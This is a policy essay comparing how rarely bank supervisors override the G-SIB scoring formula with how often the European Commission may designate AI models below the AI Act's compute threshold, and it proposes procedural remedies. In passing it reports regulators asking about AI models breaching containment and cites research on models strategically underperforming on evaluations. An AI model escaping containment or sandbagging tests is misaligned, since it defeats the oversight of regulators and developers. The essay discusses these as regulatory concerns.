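Bank supervisors rarely override the scoring formula. Their record helps predict how often the European Commission is likely to designate AI models below the compute threshold only if the reasons overrides are rare also apply to AI. Five reasons are plausible: the Basel Committee wanted few overrides, the formula produces few serious errors, supervisors gain little from an override, an override is hard to defend, and other tools are easier to use. Two other lists, for which regulators also combine a numeric test with discretion, help to tell these reasons apart.

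### Domestic banks and digital gatekeepers

EU countries keep lists of banks that are important to their national economies, called other systemically important institutions (O-SIIs) in EU law. National authorities score banks with a formula similar to the Basel one and can add others by judgment, without needing a committee of foreign supervisors to agree. The EBA (2020) counted the additions by judgment from 2015 to 2019. The table compares them with the G-SIB list, where the only apparent additions by judgment in those years were of Nordea.

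| Year | O-SIIs | Added by judgment | Share | G-SIBs | Added by judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 173 | 32 | 18% | 30 | 1 |
| 2016 | 199 | 31 | 16% | 30 | 1 |
| 2017 | 203 | 37 | 18% | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 202 | 28 | 14% | 29 | 0 |
| 2019 | 187 | 29 | 16% | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 964 | 157 | 16% | 149 | 3 (2%) |

Supervisors designated about one in six O-SIIs by judgment, eight times the share among G-SIBs. Two countries made roughly half of these additions, and some countries made none. Without those two countries' additions, the share would still be at least 8%.

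The second list comes from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. This comparison is closer to AI because the European Commission decides alone. A platform whose user numbers exceed set thresholds is presumed to be a gatekeeper, but the Commission can also designate one that misses them. It did so in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's operating system for tablets, after an investigation begun on 5 September 2023 (European Commission's *Commission designates Apple's iPadOS under the Digital Markets Act*). According to the Commission, the law covered 23 services in 2025. If iPadOS was the only one added by judgment, such additions made up about 4% of the list.

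The Commission has used its judgment more often to leave services out. Apple's iMessage met the numeric thresholds, but the Commission did not designate it because people and businesses in the EU did not use it widely or intensively, as RPC's *EU designates Apple a gatekeeper for iPadOS but not for iMessage* (2024) explains. Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* reports that the Commission also left out Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service in February 2024.

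### The Basel Committee wanted few overrides

The Committee limited overrides to exceptional cases, so they may be rare simply because supervisors follow that rule. Such a limit makes the outcome more predictable for firms and harder to influence through pressure.

The domestic lists suggest that supervisors respond to instructions about how much judgment to use. According to the EBA, the Committee left supervisors little discretion over G-SIBs because it wanted them treated consistently. For domestic banks it set only broad principles, and the EBA's guidelines let national authorities use judgment to identify banks that the score misses. Authorities used that freedom unevenly. They also choose the size of domestic buffers, and in the end-2018 data a bank with a score of 742 had the maximum buffer of 2%, while some banks with relatively high scores had buffers near zero. The EBA doubted that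 differences in systemic risk could fully explain this.

However, the rule on G-SIBs has hardly changed since 2011, and all nine documented additions were to the lists of 2011 to 2017, so something other than the rule must have reduced their number after that. A low number also does not prove that the rule works well, because it would be just as low if supervisors left serious errors uncorrected. They may have done so with the banks that shrank at year-end to lower their scores.

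The AI Act allows rebuttals only in exceptional cases but sets no such limit on designations. If the Commission followed the text, it would designate whenever the criteria supported it and accept few rebuttals. The DMA also allows rebuttals only exceptionally, yet the Commission left out at least four services above its thresholds and added one below them. This may be because companies prepare their own rebuttals, whereas the Commission has to build the case for an addition itself.

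### The formula makes few serious mistakes

A formula with 13 indicators may leave less to correct than a single figure. The Basel Committee chose several indicators partly because it considered them more robust than a small set. Averaging helps because a category that overstates a bank's importance can offset one that understates it. If *s* is the typical error of one category, *n* the number of categories and *r* the correlation between their errors, the typical error of the average is:

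```
error of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n)
```

If each of the five Basel categories is typically wrong by 50 points and the errors are unrelated, the overall score is typically wrong by 22 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the overall score is typically wrong by 39 points. Averaging helps much less when the same weakness affects several categories, as when a bank shrinks its whole balance sheet at year-end.

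The domestic lists are evidence against this explanation. O-SII scores also combine several measures, yet national authorities corrected the result far more often. But the domestic formula has to fit about 30 very different banking systems, so it may be wrong more often. Nobody has an independent measure of how much damage each bank's failure would do, so outsiders cannot check how often either formula is wrong.

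This explanation suggests that AI regulators will find more to correct. Training compute is a single figure that doesn't measure how well a developer used it or how many people depend on the model. Adding parameter count and the amount of training data would hardly help, because they largely determine compute. If the errors in the three measures had a correlation of 0.9, averaging the measures would reduce the typical error by only about 3%.

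The compute figure also comes from the provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society organisations, supported by researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. Banks also report their own figures, but supervisors review them every year and the largest banks must publish them.

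The Commission may not use designation more often even if the need grows, because it could leave the errors alone or fail to find them.

### Supervisors gain little from an override

A home supervisor can demand more capital from its own bank under national law, so it gains little from a proposal to the Basel Committee. Foreign authorities have more to gain from a higher bucket, but they face a heavier burden of proof.

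The domestic lists are the best evidence for this explanation. Supervisors in EU countries made 157 additions to their domestic lists in five years, while the only apparent additions to the G-SIB list were for Nordea. They were willing to contradict a formula when they controlled the outcome. A higher G-SIB bucket may also make no difference to a bank that already has a high domestic buffer.

There is weaker evidence that home authorities are too lenient with their own banks, and if they are, the leniency is not universal. In 2020 the EBA tested common minimum buffers for domestic banks and found that 24 of 206 (about 12%) would need a higher buffer. For some of the 24, another national buffer already covered part of the gap.

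Home supervisors added banks to the G-SIB list in 2011 and probably in later years, but little capital was at stake then, so these additions need not contradict this explanation.

Most of this reasoning does not apply to the AI Act. The Commission has no home provider the way the French supervisor has BNP Paribas, and no other authority can impose the Act's systemic-risk duties on a model below the threshold. The Commission should therefore be more willing to use its power than a bank supervisor.

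But the Commission has other reasons to hesitate. Many of the leading providers are American. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the DMA, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Researchers and civil-society groups, however, urged the Commission to use its AI powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She also wanted the regulator to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. If the Commission follows that advice, it may have little staff time left for models below the threshold.

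A model below the threshold may also come from a small European developer that the EU would like to see grow. This might influence the Commission, but that is a guess, since no known decision tests it.

### An override has to survive a challenge

A regulator that expects opposition will prefer evidence its opponents can recalculate. In the Basel procedure, the opponents are other supervisors. The BNP Paribas overrides fit this pattern because the French supervisor relied on an alternative score that the Committee had already accepted. The iPadOS decision also rested partly on a number. *EU Says Apple iPadOS Must Comply With Digital Markets Act* (iClarified, 2024) reports that Apple's business users exceeded the DMA threshold elevenfold, so iPadOS must have missed the threshold for end users.

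The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the supervisors who added banks up to 2017 published no reasons. They may have relied on numbers too, or persuaded their colleagues without them. A case based on a number is also easier to publish, so the known cases may not be typical.

The Commission is now attempting a harder case, because Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services meet neither of the DMA's user thresholds. In June 2026 it took the preliminary view that both should be gatekeepers. *Clouded Judgment*, a critical brief by the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that these would be the first designations to rest entirely on qualitative criteria, and argues that the Commission has confused being large with being a gateway. On 30 November a final decision was still some weeks away, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*.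 The investigations opened in 2025, so they have taken at least eleven months, compared with less than eight for iPadOS. This fits the expectation that cases without a decisive number take longer, but two cases are too few to prove it.

In the United States, a court has overturned this kind of supervisory judgment. The Financial Stability Oversight Council can place a financial company that is not a bank, such as an insurer, under the Federal Reserve's supervision. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014. One of them, MetLife, sued, and in 2016 a federal court annulled its designation, partly because the Council had not considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018 the Council had released the other three. It has also kept revising its approach, issuing new guidance on designation in November 2023 and proposing another version in March 2026. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*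 (2026) cites both versions in its proposal for an early-warning system for advanced AI.

This reason for restraint applies fully to the AI Act, perhaps more than to banks. A designated provider can go to court, but the Commission runs little risk of a lawsuit if it does nothing. Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's General Court ruled that Apple's challenge to the decision not to designate iMessage was inadmissible. Outsiders who think the Commission should have designated a model would probably find it at least as hard to get a hearing.

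The Commission may also have to prove more than a model's capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model with high-impact capabilities must also pose a systemic risk to be designated under Article 51. Otherwise the law would cover every leading model, even one with nearly perfect safeguards. If a court agreed, a provider could concede that its model was highly capable and still contest the designation. The Commission's guidelines limit rebuttals to arguments about capability, but a court does not have to follow them.

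The first designations below the threshold will therefore probably rest on a test result or a count of business users.

### Other tools are easier

Even a supervisor with no reason to protect its bank may choose a tool that takes less effort than an override. Bank supervisors instead changed the formula for everyone or used national requirements. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since the EBA's count of domestic banks begins in 2015 and additions to the G-SIB list stopped after 2017. But the G-SIB buffers were also growing in those years, so the timing does not show which development mattered more.

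Wolters Kluwer observes that most gatekeeper designations under the DMA also relied on the numeric thresholds, which were the fastest way to reach the law's targets and used the fewest resources.

The Commission's first months with its AI powers also follow the pattern. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to send them (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

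The scientific panel has also contributed questions to these requests, asking OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models breached containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's account of the panel's 23 November meeting does not mention an alert.

But these tools are a poor substitute for designation. A bank supervisor can use national law to make a bank hold more capital, as an override would have done. The Commission can request information about a model below the threshold, but it cannot use that request to make the provider assess and reduce systemic risks. Lowering the threshold would affect developers whose models cause no concern. The Commission can also hope that providers accept stricter duties voluntarily. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed the code of practice for general-purpose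 models, but Meta has not.

Because the Commission needs to exhaust easier tools before it designates a model, it seems more likely to delay using that power than never to use it. It may collect information first and designate the model later if the answers are alarming or the provider refuses to act.

### How far the comparison holds

The domestic lists show that similar supervisors use a similar formula much more freely when they can decide alone. This makes incentives and the need for foreign supervisors' agreement the most convincing explanations of why overrides are rare. Those explanations also apply least to the Commission, which gives a critic of the comparison a good starting point.

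| | Global banks | AI models below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FSB and national authorities, on the Basel Committee's recommendation | European Commission |
| Regular review | The whole sample, every year | None required |
| Evidence open to outsiders | 13 indicators for each large bank | Public tests and whatever the provider publishes |
| Experience | About 1,200 bank-years | About four months with full powers |
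| Another way to get the same result | National capital requirements | None for a single model |

The critic could add that AI changes much faster than banking. Nordea's score barely moved from year to year, so a supervisor could spend a year on its case without the facts changing much. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year, it falls by a quarter during a five-month designation procedure. A fixed threshold would then miss a growing number of capable models, and the Commission would need to use its discretion far more often than bank supervisors do. It might also reach a decision only after the model was out of date.

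Every bank in the sample gets a score and a supervisor's comments each year, so someone at least has the opportunity to object. AI models have no such yearly review, and nobody has to examine one trained with half the threshold amount of compute. If the Commission never designates such a model, it may have considered many and found them harmless, or it may not have considered any.

Existing work that applies bank regulation to AI is mostly about why some firms deserve stricter rules, and it does not settle how often a regulator will depart from its own threshold. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) compares a widely used model to a systemically important bank, since one error could affect much of an industry, and suggests that regulators could require developers to invest proportionately in safety research. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the G-SIB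 rules as an example of how regulators treat concentration as a source of fragility.

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the best reply to the critic. Under it, the Commission decides alone, without a home supervisor, and the technology changes quickly. Yet in the first years the Commission added only one service that did not meet all the thresholds, and that service had eleven times the required number of business users. This suggests that a regulator can be cautious without a committee of foreign colleagues.

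More fundamentally, for both banks and AI models, a regulator that designates a firm below the threshold has to say that an accepted number is wrong for that firm, using evidence the firm largely controls. A mistaken designation harms a particular company that can complain and sue. The people who may suffer if the regulator wrongly does nothing don't know it yet, so they don't ask for a stricter designation, just as Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did not in 2021. Even after they are harmed, nobody may ever connect the harm to the regulator's decision.

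On balance, the comparison suggests that overrides will be rare for AI, though probably not as rare as for global banks. If 30 AI models were listed as having systemic risk, the Commission would have added fewer than one by judgment at the G-SIB share of 2%, about one at the DMA share of 4%, and about five at the domestic banks' share of 16%. The DMA figure is the most relevant because the Commission made those decisions too, but it rests on a single case and would triple if the Commission designated both cloud services.

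### Remedies

If dangerous models are not covered by the stricter rules because overrides are rare, lawmakers could consider four changes to the procedure. Evidence from the scoring of banks supports parts of each change, and the rest is conjecture.

#### A fixed review calendar

The AI Office could review all models just below the threshold every six months and decide in each case whether to open a designation procedure. The bank record supports regular reviews as a way to make sure that someone considers these models. It also shows the value of collecting data well below the cut-off, since Silicon Valley Bank did not have to calculate a score. AI providers would have to report models above a lower figure, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, so that the AI Office knows which models to review.

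Supervisors have reviewed the G-SIB sample every year and overridden the result in about 1% of bank-years, so there is no evidence here that scheduled reviews lead to more overrides. A fixed date also encourages manipulation, as banks' year-end behaviour shows. AI providers are less able to do this because they cannot undo compute already used in training, although they could postpone further training until after a review. The six-month interval and the figure of 10²⁴ are conjecture.

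#### A duty to answer alerts

The AI Office already has two weeks after an alert to decide whether it needs to act, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Lawmakers could also require it to publish its decision and the reasons for it, without details that would help an attacker.

The bank cases suggest that publishing reasons helps outsiders understand a supervisor's decisions. Outsiders can reconstruct the BNP Paribas decisions from the French notifications, while the reason for Nordea's place on the list is still unknown. But the French supervisor used the same sentence in 2023 and 2025, so a supervisor can meet a duty to give reasons while explaining very little. A useful statement of reasons would have to address each criterion in Annex XIII and state what evidence would change the decision.

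Such a duty might lead to more designations, but this is conjecture. Panel members might send more alerts if they could expect a proper answer, or the Commission might become more careful because each answer would bind it in later cases. The duty would also achieve nothing without a working panel. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained full powers. It did not appoint the panel until ten months into that period.

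#### A second metric

A second measure could trigger a review whenever its result differs from the one based on compute. The bank record supports this remedy most, because the only overrides since 2017 followed a second score, and the American rules use one to set higher buffers automatically.

Since 2016, the European Central Bank (ECB) has also compared the buffers that national authorities propose for domestic banks with minimum rates based on each bank's score. If a proposal is too low, the ECB can object or impose a higher buffer, but it cannot change which banks are on the list. The ECB (2025) later found that its own measure considered a bank's importance only to its home country, and it is phasing in a method that also considers the banking union as a whole. A second metric therefore needs regular correction, just as the first does.

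For AI, the trigger could be how a model's test results compare with those of the best available model. Suppose the AI Office has to open a review when a model reaches 90% of the best score in at least two of four fields. The hypothetical model from the earlier example solves 71% of a set of security problems and the best model solves 78%, so it reaches 91% of the best score in that field. It is clearly behind in biology, law and general knowledge, so the AI Office would not have to open a review. If the rule required only one field, the AI Office would have to open one. The bank record doesn't help in choosing between requiring one field and requiring two.

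Test results are also easier to distort than a bank's balance sheet. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* cites research on language models that strategically underperform on evaluations. A provider could also tune a model to score just below the trigger. The AI Office would probably need to run some of the tests itself, without publishing the questions in advance.

#### A lower burden of proof for adding than for removing

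Lawmakers could make it easier to add a model to the list than to remove one. For instance, an alert from the panel could create a presumption of systemic risk that the provider would have to rebut.

The Basel standard already treats home supervisors in this way, and the record partly fits the rule, with nine additions and between two and four decreases. But no home supervisor moved a listed bank to a higher bucket despite the lighter burden, and the additions stopped in 2017 although the burden had not changed. The DMA is even less encouraging, because companies escaped the presumption more often than the Commission added a service, even though the burden of proof is on the companies.

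Changing who must produce the evidence might work better than changing how strong it must be, because the Commission would no longer need to build the whole case itself. This is conjecture, and the change might also force a small developer to pay for extensive tests because 31 of 60 experts suspected a risk. The existing right to request a reassessment after six months would limit the damage from a mistake, but only if the Commission had to decide by a fixed date.
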